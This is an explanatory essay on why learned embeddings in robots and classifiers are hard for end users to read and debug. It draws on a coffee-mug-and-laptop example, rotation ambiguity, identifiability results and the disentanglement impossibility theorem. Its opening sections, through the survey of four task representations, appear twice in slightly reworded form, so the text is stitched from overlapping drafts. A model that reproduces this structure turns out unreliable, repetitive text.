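# Why learned embeddings are hard for users to read and debug, and how their dimensions can be made readable

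## Embeddings, end users and readable dimensions

An embedding is the list of numbers that a trained neural network produces from an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a robot's camera view. The later parts of the network work from that list, so anything it omits or mixes up can affect the system's behavior. Image classifiers, search engines, recommender systems and robots depend on embeddings. Their users usually cannot tell what any single number stands for, and when a system fails they cannot identify the wrong number. Researchers working on readable dimensions try to give the numbers meanings that a person can state, check and correct.

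Suppose a household robot is carrying a mug of coffee across a desk. It correctly holds the mug upright, but its path runs directly over an open laptop. The owner wants the mug to stay well clear of the laptop, so she pushes the arm aside. Many robots treat such a push as a disturbance and return to the old path once she lets go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the push as evidence about her objective. What a learning algorithm can infer from that evidence depends on the numbers the robot's software uses to describe the task.

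### From parameters to dimensions

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The multipliers are most of the network's parameters. Training starts with random parameter values, compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs on many examples, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the outputs of a middle layer change with the input. Those outputs for a given input are its embedding.

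If that layer outputs 64 numbers, the embedding has 64 dimensions, and each input becomes a point in a 64-dimensional space. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) write this mapping as a function $\phi_R: O_R^t \to \mathbb{R}^d$, which takes the robot's last $t$ observations and returns $d$ real numbers. The designer sets $d$ far below the size of the raw observations.

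An engineer could also write out the list. Its entries would then be features, which are aspects of the input that a person can name: how far the mug tilts, how close it comes to the laptop, how high it travels above the desk. The tasks in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) depend on nearly the same features, since the arm has to stay close to a table, avoid passing above a laptop or carry a cup upright. The robot scores each possible path with a reward function, in the simplest case a weighted sum of the features, and learns by finding the weights.

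In an invented example, the robot's planned path has a tilt of 0 and a closeness to the laptop of 0.9. After the owner pushes the robot, its path has a tilt of 0 and a closeness of 0.2. Only closeness changed, so the algorithm raises only the penalty on closeness. A learned embedding might represent the same two paths as (0.41, −1.20, 2.37) before the push and (0.18, −0.85, 2.90) after it. All three entries changed, so the algorithm will adjust three weights, and the owner cannot tell which of them relates to the laptop or what else she has just altered.

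A neural network can also compute a named feature, so "hand-written against learned" is a slightly misleading name for this contrast. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) train a separate network for a single feature, such as horizontal distance from the laptop, using movements in which a person guides the robot's arm outwards from above the laptop. An embedding differs in that training produces all its dimensions jointly, and no dimension has its own definition.

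The weakness of hand-written lists is that somebody has to think of every relevant feature. If the list omits closeness to the laptop, the algorithm has to attribute the owner's push to tilt or height, and it will learn something false about her. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues hold that even expert designers cannot specify every relevant feature for most real tasks. This is why engineers turned to learned representations.

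### Spurious correlation and the three tasks of debugging

Suppose the owner gives up pushing and demonstrates the task once, guiding the arm in an arc around the laptop with the mug upright. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues point out that many explanations fit such a demonstration. She may want the arm to keep its distance from the laptop, she may have kept the mug upright only by chance, or she may like curved trajectories. If the laptop was in the middle of the desk, she may also have wanted the arm to avoid the middle of the desk. These explanations imply different movements when something changes. If the laptop is moved to the left, a robot that has learned to avoid the middle may carry the coffee straight over the laptop.

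The link between the middle of the desk and the owner's wishes is a spurious correlation, a regularity that holds in the training data but not in use. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar failure in a robot arm that carries coffee past a laptop and a vase. The arm uses two learned features, distance to the laptop and distance to the vase. Although the laptop feature has a sensible name, its value depends on where the laptop stood during training. When the laptop moves and the person pushes the arm away from it, the feature's value implies that the arm was already far enough away and the push was unnecessary, so the algorithm cannot attribute the push to the laptop.

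Debugging means finding the cause of a failure and removing it without causing new ones. Splitting this into noticing, diagnosis and repair is useful because one step can be easy and another hopeless in the same system.

The mug's owner can easily notice the problem because she can see the mug hanging over her keyboard, but problems with a medical classifier are harder to notice. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes how Zech and colleagues found that their X-ray network was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of scanner rather than anything about the patient's lungs. A list of correct predictions would not have revealed this. Rudin adds that an interpretable model would have exposed the problem, which is plausible, but she does not test the claim.

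Embeddings cause the most trouble when a user tries to diagnose a failure. If a path goes over the laptop, the network may have failed to register the laptop, placed it somewhere else, or registered it correctly but given it too little weight. The path looks the same in each case, and Bobu, Peng and colleagues note that behaviour rarely reveals the underlying reason for a failure.

Engineers have begun to automate some of this work. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, receives the robot's sensor inputs, task and actions, and proposes a reason for each failure. The action record helps to separate bad plans from bad execution. Models fine-tuned for the job sometimes produced made-up explanations in unfamiliar environments, where general-purpose models performed better. An explanation such as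 "the robot dropped the pot" comes from outside the network and does not locate the fault in the embedding. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) analyzes the embedding itself. It fits sparse autoencoders to large robot models such as OpenVLA. These are networks that rewrite an embedding as a longer vector with few active entries. The method combines a failure monitor with a rule for naming those entries.

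Repair can fail even when the person makes no mistake. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), a two-armed robot carries a bag of groceries towards a hat that is in its way. The person pushes one arm away from the hat, which also moves it closer to the other arm. An algorithm that interprets this correction in isolation infers that the person wants the robot to squeeze the bag. The correction fixes the path but also teaches the robot a new fault, which the person doesn't discover until the groceries are damaged.

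### Four ways to represent a task

Bobu, Peng and colleagues reviewed over 100 papers on robot learning and sorted the representations into four kinds. They judged each by whether it captures what the person cares about, whether it leaves out what is irrelevant, how much effort it takes from people, and whether people can understand it. (They also propose a formula for how well a robot's representation matches a person's, and reprint a few measured comparisons.)

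When a robot learns from raw observations, its software passes camera images and joint angles directly to one large network, which learns the behaviour end to end. The input contains everything the sensors recorded, but good performance across varied conditions can take thousands of demonstrations for each task. Meta-learning, which prepares a network on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one, reduces that number, but somebody has to know in advance which tasks will come up. The reviewers rate this approach as a black box. Users can look at the camera image but can't read the function that the network applies to it.

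In a **feature set**, each dimension is one concrete aspect of the task, which makes it easy to read. However, someone has to list, program or teach the features, and this work grows with every feature added. An incomplete list leads the robot to wrong conclusions about its user, as with the missing laptop feature above, and irrelevant features make spurious correlations more likely.

How much human effort a learned embedding requires depends on where its training signal comes from. Unsupervised methods train a network on a proxy task, such as reconstructing the camera image or predicting the next one. The designer then uses the vector that the network computes along the way and discards the output image. End users don't have to label anything, but the designer has to find a proxy task that forces the right information into the vector. Supervised methods ask people for labels or other input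 about the representation itself, which takes more of their time but is more likely to capture what they care about. Both kinds of embedding are rated as ones that "may be interpretable to the system designer", with no mention of the end user.

**Graphs** represent information as nodes and the links between them. In a knowledge graph, the nodes might be "mug" and "table" and the link "on top of"; other graphs break a task into subtasks or record which variables depend on which. Graphs are also easy to read, and a person can ask how the robot's behaviour would change if one link changed. However, building and maintaining a graph takes a lot of work. The number of possible links grows with the square of the number of nodes, so ten objects allow ninety directed pairs for each type of relation. Newer methods reduce this work by learning embeddings of the graph, but the result is somewhat less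 readable.

The reviewers' general lesson is that better structure brings a better match with the person but always requires more human effort. I would put more weight on who makes that effort.

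## Embeddings, end users and readable dimensions

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained neural network produces from an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a robot's camera view. Later parts of the network work from this list, so anything it omits or muddles can affect what the system does. Image classifiers, search engines, recommender systems and robots all depend on embeddings. Their users usually cannot tell what any single number stands for, and when the system fails they cannot identify which number is wrong. Researchers try to make these dimensions readable by giving the numbers meanings that a person can state, check and correct.

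For example, a household robot might carry a mug of coffee across a desk, correctly holding it upright but moving it directly over an open laptop. The owner pushes the arm aside to keep the mug well away from the laptop. Robot controllers have traditionally treated such a push as a disturbance and returned to the old path once the person let go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) treats it as evidence about the owner's objective. What a learning algorithm can conclude from that evidence depends on the numbers the robot's software uses to describe the task.

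### From parameters to dimensions

A neural network does simple arithmetic in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The multipliers are most of the network's parameters. Training starts with random parameter values, compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs on many examples, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the numbers a middle layer produces still depend on the input. Those numbers are the input's embedding.

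If that layer outputs 64 numbers, the embedding has 64 dimensions, and each input becomes a point in a 64-dimensional space. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, write this mapping as a function $\phi_R: O_R^t \to \mathbb{R}^d$, which takes the robot's last $t$ observations and returns $d$ real numbers. The designer picks $d$ and keeps it far below the size of the raw observations.

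An engineer could also write the list out. Its entries would then be features, which are aspects of the input that a person can name, such as how far the mug tilts, how close it comes to the laptop and how high it travels above the desk. The tasks in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) depend on much the same features, since the arm has to stay close to a table, avoid passing above a laptop or carry a cup upright. The robot scores each possible path with a reward function. In the simplest case, this function is a weighted sum of the features, and the robot learns the weights.

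Suppose the robot's planned path has a tilt of 0 and a closeness to the laptop of 0.9, and the owner's push changes it to a path with a tilt of 0 and a closeness of 0.2. Only closeness changed, so the algorithm raises only the penalty on closeness. With a learned embedding, the same two paths might be (0.41, −1.20, 2.37) before the push and (0.18, −0.85, 2.90) after it. All three entries changed, so the algorithm adjusts three weights, and the owner cannot tell which of them relates to the laptop or what else she has changed.

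A neural network can also compute a named feature, so "hand-written against learned" is a slightly misleading name for this contrast. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) train a network for a single feature, such as horizontal distance from the laptop, using movements in which a person guides the robot arm from above the laptop outwards. An embedding differs because training produces all its dimensions jointly, and no dimension has its own definition.

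Whoever writes a feature list by hand has to think of every relevant feature. If closeness to the laptop is missing from the list, the algorithm has to explain the owner's push by tilt or height, and it will learn something false about her. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues hold that even expert designers cannot specify every relevant feature for most real tasks. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* therefore includes experiments with robots that lack one or all of the features.

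### Spurious correlation and debugging

Suppose the owner gives up pushing and demonstrates the task once, guiding the arm in an arc around the laptop with the mug upright. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues point out that many explanations fit such a demonstration. She may want distance from the laptop, she may care only about keeping the cup upright, or she may like curved trajectories. If the laptop was in the middle of the desk, she may also have wanted the arm to avoid the middle. These explanations imply different behavior when the scene changes. If she moves the laptop to the left, a robot that has learned to avoid the middle may carry the coffee straight over it.

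The link between the middle of the desk and the owner's wishes is a spurious correlation, a regularity that holds in the training data but not in use. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar failure, in which a robot arm carries coffee past a laptop and a vase using two learned features, distance to the laptop and distance to the vase. The laptop feature depends on where the laptop stood during training. When the laptop moves and a person pushes the arm away from it, the feature's value implies that the arm was already far enough away, so the algorithm cannot attribute the push to the laptop.

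Debugging means finding the cause of a failure and removing it without causing new failures. Splitting it into noticing, diagnosing and repairing the failure is useful because a system can make one of these steps easy and another nearly impossible.

The mug's owner can easily notice the problem because she can see the mug hanging over her keyboard. Problems in a medical classifier are harder to notice. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recounts how Zech and colleagues found that their X-ray network was relying on the word "portable" in the images, which reflects the equipment used rather than anything medical. Counting correct predictions would not have revealed this. Rudin adds that such a problem could never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, which is plausible, but she does not test the claim.

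The biggest problem with embeddings is diagnosing failures. A path over the laptop could mean that the network doesn't detect the laptop, that it detects it in the wrong place, or that it detects it correctly but gives it too little weight. The path looks the same in each case, and Bobu, Peng and colleagues note that behaviour rarely reveals the reason for a failure.

Engineers have begun to automate some of this work. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, receives the robot's sensor inputs, task and actions, and proposes a reason for each failure. The action record helps to separate bad plans from bad execution. Models fine-tuned for the job sometimes produced made-up explanations in unfamiliar environments, and general-purpose models did better there. These explanations come from outside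 the robot's own network and do not locate the fault in its embedding. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) examines the network itself. It fits sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an embedding as a longer vector with few active entries, to large robot models such as OpenVLA, and combines a failure monitor with a rule for naming what it finds.

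Correcting a robot can introduce a new fault even when the person makes no mistake. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), a two-armed robot carries a bag of groceries past an obstacle, a hat. The person moves one arm away from the hat and therefore closer to the other arm. An algorithm that interprets this correction in isolation infers that the person wants the robot to squeeze the bag. The arm now clears the hat, but the user may not discover the new fault until the next trip.

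### Four ways to represent a task

Bobu, Peng and colleagues reviewed over 100 papers on robot learning and sorted the representations into raw observations, feature sets, embeddings and graphs. They judged each by whether it captures what the person cares about, whether it leaves out what is irrelevant, how much effort it takes from people, and whether people can understand it. (They also propose a formula for how well a robot's representation matches a person's, and reprint a few measured comparisons.)

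With raw observations, the robot's software passes camera images and joint angles directly to one large network, which learns the behaviour end to end. The input keeps everything the sensors recorded. Good performance across varied conditions can take thousands of demonstrations for each task. Meta-learning, which prepares a network on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one, reduces that number but requires someone to know in advance which tasks will come up. The reviewers rate this approach a black box. Anyone can look at the camera image, but nobody can read the function that the network applies to it.

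Feature sets are highly readable because each dimension is one concrete aspect of the task. However, someone has to list, program or teach the features. An incomplete list causes the same problem as the missing laptop feature, and irrelevant features make spurious correlations more likely.

The human effort needed to train an embedding depends on where the training signal comes from. Unsupervised methods use a proxy task, such as reconstructing the camera image or predicting the next one. The designer keeps the vector that the network computes during this task and doesn't need the task's output. The end user labels nothing, but the designer has to find a proxy task that forces the right information into the vector. Supervised methods use labels or other input from people about the representation itself, which takes more of their time but is more likely to capture what they care about. The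 reviewers write that both kinds "may be interpretable to the system designer", but they don't mention the end user.

A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. In a knowledge graph, the nodes might be "mug" and "table" and the link "on top of". Other graphs break a task into subtasks or record which variables depend on which. Graphs are also easy to read, and a person can test how one part of the graph affects the robot's behaviour. Building and maintaining a graph takes a lot of work. The number of possible links grows with the square of the number of nodes, so ten objects allow ninety directed pairs for each type of relation. Newer methods reduce the work by learning embeddings of the graph, but the result is less readable.

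### What the review claims about debugging

Bobu, Peng and colleagues call end-to-end models overparameterised, meaning that they have more adjustable parameters than they need to fit the training data, and "inherently uninterpretable and tough to debug in case of failure" as a result. The quoted sentence ends a passage on meta-learning and, read strictly, covers only meta-learned models. But just before it they describe end-to-end models in general as overparameterised, so it is fair to apply the quotation to those models too.

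They do not explain why having many parameters would make a model hard to debug. The only source they cite is Rudin, who makes a different argument and never mentions overparameterisation. Rudin counts deep networks as black boxes because they are highly recursive functions, too complicated for a person to comprehend, and she says such models are difficult to troubleshoot. She adds that using a second model to explain the first can make matters worse, since there are then two models to troubleshoot. Overparameterisation may still make models hard to debug, but Rudin's argument does not show that it does.

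The claim about embeddings has even less support. Bobu, Peng and colleagues write that unsupervised embeddings, "like all learned latent representations" (another name for embeddings), are difficult for end users to interpret, but they cite nothing for this and report no user study. The word "all" is also too strong, because they go on to discuss embeddings whose dimensions are readable enough for people to label examples with the values directly.

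That discussion contains their most constructive idea, which is targeted feedback. If a representation has, or can take on, a form that people understand, a person can correct a particular dimension or feature and not only the output. The mug's owner could tell the robot that its closeness value is too low for this path, instead of pushing the arm and hoping the robot infers the problem. They present this as something readable dimensions make possible, and how well it works is a separate question.

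### Who does the reading

Whether an embedding is readable depends on the reader as well as the embedding, so its designer may be able to interpret it when its user cannot. An end user, such as a robot's owner, uses or teaches the system but did not build it. A domain expert, such as a radiologist, knows the subject matter but may never have trained a network. A model developer can inspect the network's internals and run experiments on it.

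*Σ-LeWM* (2026) illustrates how developers read embeddings. It presents a world model for robot control, a network that predicts how a scene will change, and inspects its embeddings with principal component analysis, which compresses them to the few directions along which they vary most. The resulting plots colour each point by a physical quantity from the task. Linear probes then check whether a weighted sum of the dimensions recovers that quantity on new data. These methods require true measurements of the quantities, access to the network and some practice with scatter plots. They also find patterns spread over many dimensions, so a good result does not show what a single dimension means. They are of little use to the owner of the mug. Much interpretability work is likewise meant for researchers. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*,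 describe much of it as a bridge to simpler spaces that human researchers can understand.

Domain experts often have knowledge that developers lack. A developer might discover that one corner of an X-ray drives the prediction, but only somebody who knows the hospital would recognise what the word in that corner implies about the scanner and the patient. Rudin concludes that interpretability is domain-specific and has no all-purpose definition.

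*Interpretable Latent Spaces for Learning from Demonstration* (2018) is an early attempt to fit an embedding to a particular user's vocabulary. A person supplies symbols, and the method ties them to the embedding through classifiers that each use a single dimension. The same data yield different representations for different sets of symbols.

A dimension is readable if a person can state what it means, then predict and check its value on new inputs. A clear name is not enough. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the meaning of "distance to the laptop" seems obvious, but moving the laptop and looking at the value shows that the dimension means something else.

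## Why a learned dimension need not mean anything

Training adjusts a network according to its outputs, and a network can arrange the same information internally in many ways that produce the same outputs. Few of those arrangements give each dimension a single feature that a person could name. An embedding can therefore contain all the information the mug's owner cares about without containing any number she could interpret or safely change.

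### Four meanings of "the network knows"

A developer who says that an embedding "knows" how far the mug is from the laptop could mean four different things.

She may mean that the information is present, so that some function, however complicated, can compute the distance from the embedding. For example, if the embedding consists of two numbers, the positions of the mug and the laptop along the edge of the desk, the distance is present because it is the absolute difference between them.

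She may mean that a linear map recovers the distance, so that some weighted sum of the dimensions equals it on every input. No weighted sum of the two positions does this, because moving the mug to the right increases the distance if the laptop is on its left and reduces it if the laptop is on its right, and no fixed weight can do both. Linear recovery is useful for the network's own computation as well as for the developer, because each layer starts by computing weighted sums. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that a neuron in the next layer can select a linearly stored feature in a single step.

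The owner may mean that one dimension carries only the distance, which she needs if she is going to read the value directly. If four other dimensions also hold copies of the distance, she can still read it, but overwriting one copy doesn't change the others.

Or she may mean that the model uses the distance, so that changing the stored value changes the output. An embedding can contain information that the model doesn't use. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) analyses classifiers that multiply an embedding by a learned matrix to get class scores. If the matrix maps a direction to zero, whatever the embedding stores along that direction has no effect on the training loss, so it can be anything. If the robot's embedding recorded the mug's colour in such a direction, a linear probe would recover the colour perfectly, but overwriting it would not change how the arm moves.

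If a feature has its own dimension in an embedding, it is linearly recoverable, and if it is linearly recoverable, the embedding contains it. But an embedding can contain a feature that isn't linearly recoverable, and a linearly recoverable feature can be spread across several dimensions. None of these three properties guarantees that the model uses the feature.

### The same reward from different axes

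Let $x$ be the mug's distance from the laptop and $y$ its tilt. Suppose the reward $2x - y$ expresses what the owner wants: distance is good, tilt is bad, and distance counts double. A robot could store $x$ and $y$ themselves, or it could store

$$z_1 = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}.$$

This turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them. No information is lost, since $x = (z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $y = (z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$. Substituting these into the reward gives

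$$2x - y = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}z_1 + \frac{3}{\sqrt2}z_2 \approx 0.707\,z_1 + 2.121\,z_2.$$

A path with $x = 2$ and $y = 1$ has a reward of 3. Its rotated coordinates are $z_1 = 2.121$ and $z_2 = 0.707$, and the new weights also give 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. The two versions give the same reward for every other path too, so no amount of feedback about paths can provide a reason to prefer $x$ and $y$ to $z_1$ and $z_2$.

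The penalty that engineers often put on large weights doesn't help here. The usual penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$ in the unmixed version and $0.5 + 4.5 = 5$ in the mixed one. A penalty on the absolute weights, which engineers use to push weights towards zero, is lower for the mixed version, at 2.83 against 3. It is lowest when the whole reward is on one dimension, which is again a mixture of distance and tilt.

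Suppose the owner wants more distance and can edit the embedding. Starting from $x = 2$ and $y = 1$, raising $z_2$ by 1 increases the distance to 2.71 but also cuts the tilt to 0.29. Raising $z_1$ by 1 adds the same distance but increases the tilt to 1.71, which may spill the coffee. Editing the weights has the same problem. If she raises the weight on $z_1$ by 1, the reward becomes $2.71x - 0.29y$, and the penalty on tilt falls to less than a third of its previous size.

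The rotation does not harm every kind of learning. If the owner pushes the arm away from the laptop and the algorithm changes each weight in proportion to the change in its dimension, it learns the same new reward with either set of axes. The rotation causes problems for a person who wants to read or correct one number at a time.

The same is true for other angles and for more than two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues explain that multiplying an embedding by any invertible matrix $M$, and the weights that follow by $M^{-1}$, gives a model identical to the original. Of the infinitely many rotations and reflections in two dimensions, only eight keep $x$ and $y$ on separate axes, by swapping the two or flipping their signs.

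### A perfect score without a readable dimension

In their review of robot representations, Bobu and colleagues propose a measure of how well a robot's embedding $\phi_R$ aligns with the features $\phi_H$ that a person has in mind:

$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \lVert F^{T}\phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H)\rVert^2 - \lambda \dim(\Phi_R).$$

Here $o_R$ and $o_H$ are what the robot and the person observe in the situation $s$. The matrix $F$ holds the weights of the best linear map from the robot's numbers to the person's features, and the first term is the squared error of that map. The second term subtracts $\lambda$ for every dimension, to discourage the robot from storing irrelevant information.

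If the person thinks in terms of $x$ and $y$ and the robot stores $z_1$ and $z_2$, then $F$ undoes the rotation, so the error is zero and the score is $-2\lambda$. A robot that stores $x$ and $y$ directly gets the same score, and no two-dimensional embedding can do better. The score depends on how well a linear map can recover the person's features, whether or not any single dimension means anything.

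Bobu and colleagues made this choice because they want recovery to be easy, and fitting a more complicated translation could require a lot of labels from the person. They also argue that explanation then takes little extra work, because the robot can show people examples labelled with its translated features. This works in the mug example, where the software could display $x$ and $y$ and turn a request for one more unit of distance into an increase of 0.707 in both $z_1$ and $z_2$. But someone has to list the features again, and the translation has to hold when the desk looks different. The owner would be reading the translation, so she would depend on it being right.

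The same caution applies to an earlier study they cite. Bobu and others found that features taught one at a time had a third of the alignment error of raw observations, although noise in the learned features could eliminate the advantage. The study compared rewards built as weighted sums of the representation, and a rotated representation can produce all the same rewards.

### Which ambiguities matter

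A quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions of the method fix it uniquely. Exact recovery of hidden features is too much to ask, because no data can determine whether distance should come before tilt or whether the robot should count in centimetres or inches. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives a more useful definition. A representation is identifiable up to permutation and component-wise transformations if each learned dimension satisfies

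$$Z_j = \psi_j\bigl(Z^*_{\pi(j)}\bigr),$$

where $Z^*$ are the true factors, $\pi$ reorders them and each $\psi_j$ is an invertible function of one number. A person can live with this, since she only has to work out which dimension is which and how its scale runs. There is also a weaker, block-wise version, in which a group of dimensions corresponds to a group of factors but the factors inside the group may be mixed.

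An unknown rotation is much worse. Statisticians have long had this problem with factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, write the model as $\mathbf{x} = B\mathbf{z} + \varepsilon$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is now the whole list of measurements, $\mathbf{z}$ the factors, $B$ the table of weights linking them and $\varepsilon$ noise. For any rotation matrix $P$,

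$$B\mathbf{z} = (BP)(P^{T}\mathbf{z}).$$

If the factors follow independent standard normal distributions, the rotated factors $P^T\mathbf{z}$ do as well, because their joint distribution is the same in every direction. The rotated model therefore fits the data exactly as well as the original, so we cannot identify the true table $B$ from the data.

Retraining a network gives some idea of how large this ambiguity is in practice. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) measured how closely one model's embedding could be mapped onto that of another model with the same design and training data. For two runs of the language model Pythia-160M, matching dimension to dimension left an average error of 0.219, as a fraction of the width of the embedding space. Allowing a rotation and a change of scale reduced the error to 0.150,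 and allowing any linear map reduced it to 0.131. For two runs of the image classifier ResNet-18, the errors were 0.382, 0.206 and 0.175. In both cases, the two runs had learned more similar geometry than a comparison of individual dimensions would suggest.

Nelson and colleagues distinguish consistency across runs, which they call statistical identifiability, from agreement with the real factors behind the data, which they call structural identifiability. The distinction matters for debugging because two robots could agree perfectly, both storing $z_1$ and $z_2$, even if those dimensions don't match the real factors.

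### The impossibility theorem

Unsupervised disentanglement was an attempt to learn readable dimensions without human labels. In a disentangled representation, changing one factor of the scene changes only one dimension. The usual tool was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few random numbers and reconstructs the image from them, with an extra penalty to make those numbers independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that independence does not guarantee disentanglement.

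Their theorem starts with two or more independent factors $\mathbf{z}$ that have a probability density. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(\mathbf{z})$ has exactly the same distribution as $\mathbf{z}$, although every output of $f$ depends on every input. The proof builds such a function in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
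2. Stretch each percentile into a standard normal variable. The points now form a round cloud.
3. Rotate the cloud with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries. The cloud looks the same, but every coordinate now mixes all the factors.
4. Undo the stretching and then the percentiles, which restores the original distributions.

Suppose one program generates images from factors $\mathbf{z}$. Another starts from $f(\mathbf{z})$, where $f$ is an invertible function that mixes the factors, then recovers $\mathbf{z}$ and generates images in the same way. Both programs produce the same distribution of images, so a method that uses only the images must produce the same representation for both. If that representation separates the factors of the first program, it mixes those of the second.

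The conversion to percentiles makes the theorem stronger than the argument about factor analysis. If two independent factors are uniformly distributed, the points fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates are no longer independent, since near a corner you can estimate one coordinate closely from the other. A method that permits only linear mixing can therefore detect the rotation and reverse it. Independent component analysis (ICA) works this way, and Moran and Aragam explain that this is why it needs non-normal factors. The theorem also permits curved transformations, which reshape the square into a round cloud before rotating it, so the coordinates stay independent and the rotation can't be detected.

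Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility of disentanglement. Real scenes may have structure that a method can exploit, but the method has to assume something about both the model and the data. Their proof covers only independent factors, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

They then trained more than 12,000 models, using six existing methods, six strengths of the penalty, seven sets of simple images and fifty random seeds. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A model with poor settings often scored higher than one with good settings because it had a luckier seed.

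Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognise a lucky training run, one whose dimensions happen to match the true factors, without labels for those factors. When they used one score on one data set to choose settings, then tested those settings with a different score on a different data set, the chosen model did at least as well as a random one in only 54.9% of trials, close to chance. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the journal version of their study, adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one score but not by another. These experiments used toy images with known factors, which should be an easy case.

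### What extra information buys

The ways around the theorem all add information that a rotation would destroy. Locatello and colleagues suggest weak supervision, such as knowing which images share a factor, as well as interaction with the scene and the order of frames in a video. For the mug, two photographs in which only the laptop has moved would be enough to expose the rotated axes. The distance $x$ changes between the two photographs and the tilt $y$ does not, but $z_1$ and $z_2$ both change. A training rule that allows only one dimension to change would rule out $z_1$ and $z_2$ without anyone having to label the laptop.

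Moran and Aragam divide the remedies into restricting the model and collecting richer data. One restriction uses anchor features, measurements that depend on a single hidden factor. If every factor has at least two anchor features, the true table $B$ contains a pattern of zeros that a rotation would replace with nonzero values. Richer data can come from interventions. In their genetics example, researchers switch off particular genes in some cells and compare them with untreated cells. Causal representation learning uses such differences between environments to find hidden factors and the links between them.

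These assumptions can fail without anyone noticing. A measurement that looks like an anchor may depend on two factors, or a laptop moved by hand may cast a shadow that changes the mug's appearance. The guarantee then no longer applies, but the software still produces a list of dimensions.

Several results from 2026 need fewer labels but make stronger assumptions about the world. *DSReg* (2026) starts from LeJEPA, which trains a network to predict the embedding of one observation from the embedding of a related one. When the hidden factors are normally distributed and meet certain other conditions, this training recovers them only up to a rotation. *DSReg* adds a further penalty and claims to recover the individual factors, apart from their order and signs.

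Nelson and colleagues instead apply ICA after training. Across their pairs of retrained models, ICA closed between 25% and 59% of the gap between dimension-by-dimension matching and the best rotation. On four disentanglement benchmarks, it raised an ordinary autoencoder's average modularity score, which measures how far each dimension encodes only one factor, from 0.39 to 0.65. The best specialised method reached 0.59. However, the proof assumes that the factors are independent and non-normal, that reconstruction is perfect, and that small changes to the factors cause comparably small changes to the image. The researchers also followed a protocol that uses labels to help pick the best models, so an engineer without labels may not reach these scores.

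They also ran a more practical test on microscope images of cells. They took embeddings from a large model and trained a classifier to detect whether a gene had been disrupted. For the gene MTOR, on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance, the classifier scored 0.690 after simple rescaling of the embedding, 0.705 after ICA and 0.679 after a random rotation. All three versions contain the same information, but the classifier is a set of decision trees, which split the data on one dimension at a time, so, like a human reader, it does better with some axes than with others. The gain from ICA was small, and nobody asked biologists whether they could interpret the new dimensions.

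### Three features in two dimensions

A network may also store more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. No rotation can then give each feature its own axis, as the right rotation could in the cases discussed so far, where there was a dimension for every feature.

Suppose a robot needs to register three things that each happen rarely: the laptop is too close, the mug is tilting, or a hand is in the way. It has two dimensions, and it represents each event by an arrow of length 1. The arrows point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

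| Event | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop close | 1 | 0 |
| Mug tilting | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| Hand in the way | −0.5 | −0.866 |

To check for an event, the network multiplies the embedding by the event's arrow, entry by entry, and adds the results. If only the laptop is close, the embedding is (1, 0), and the checks give 1 for the laptop and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into the correct answer of 1, 0 and 0. By symmetry, the check works the same way for the other events.

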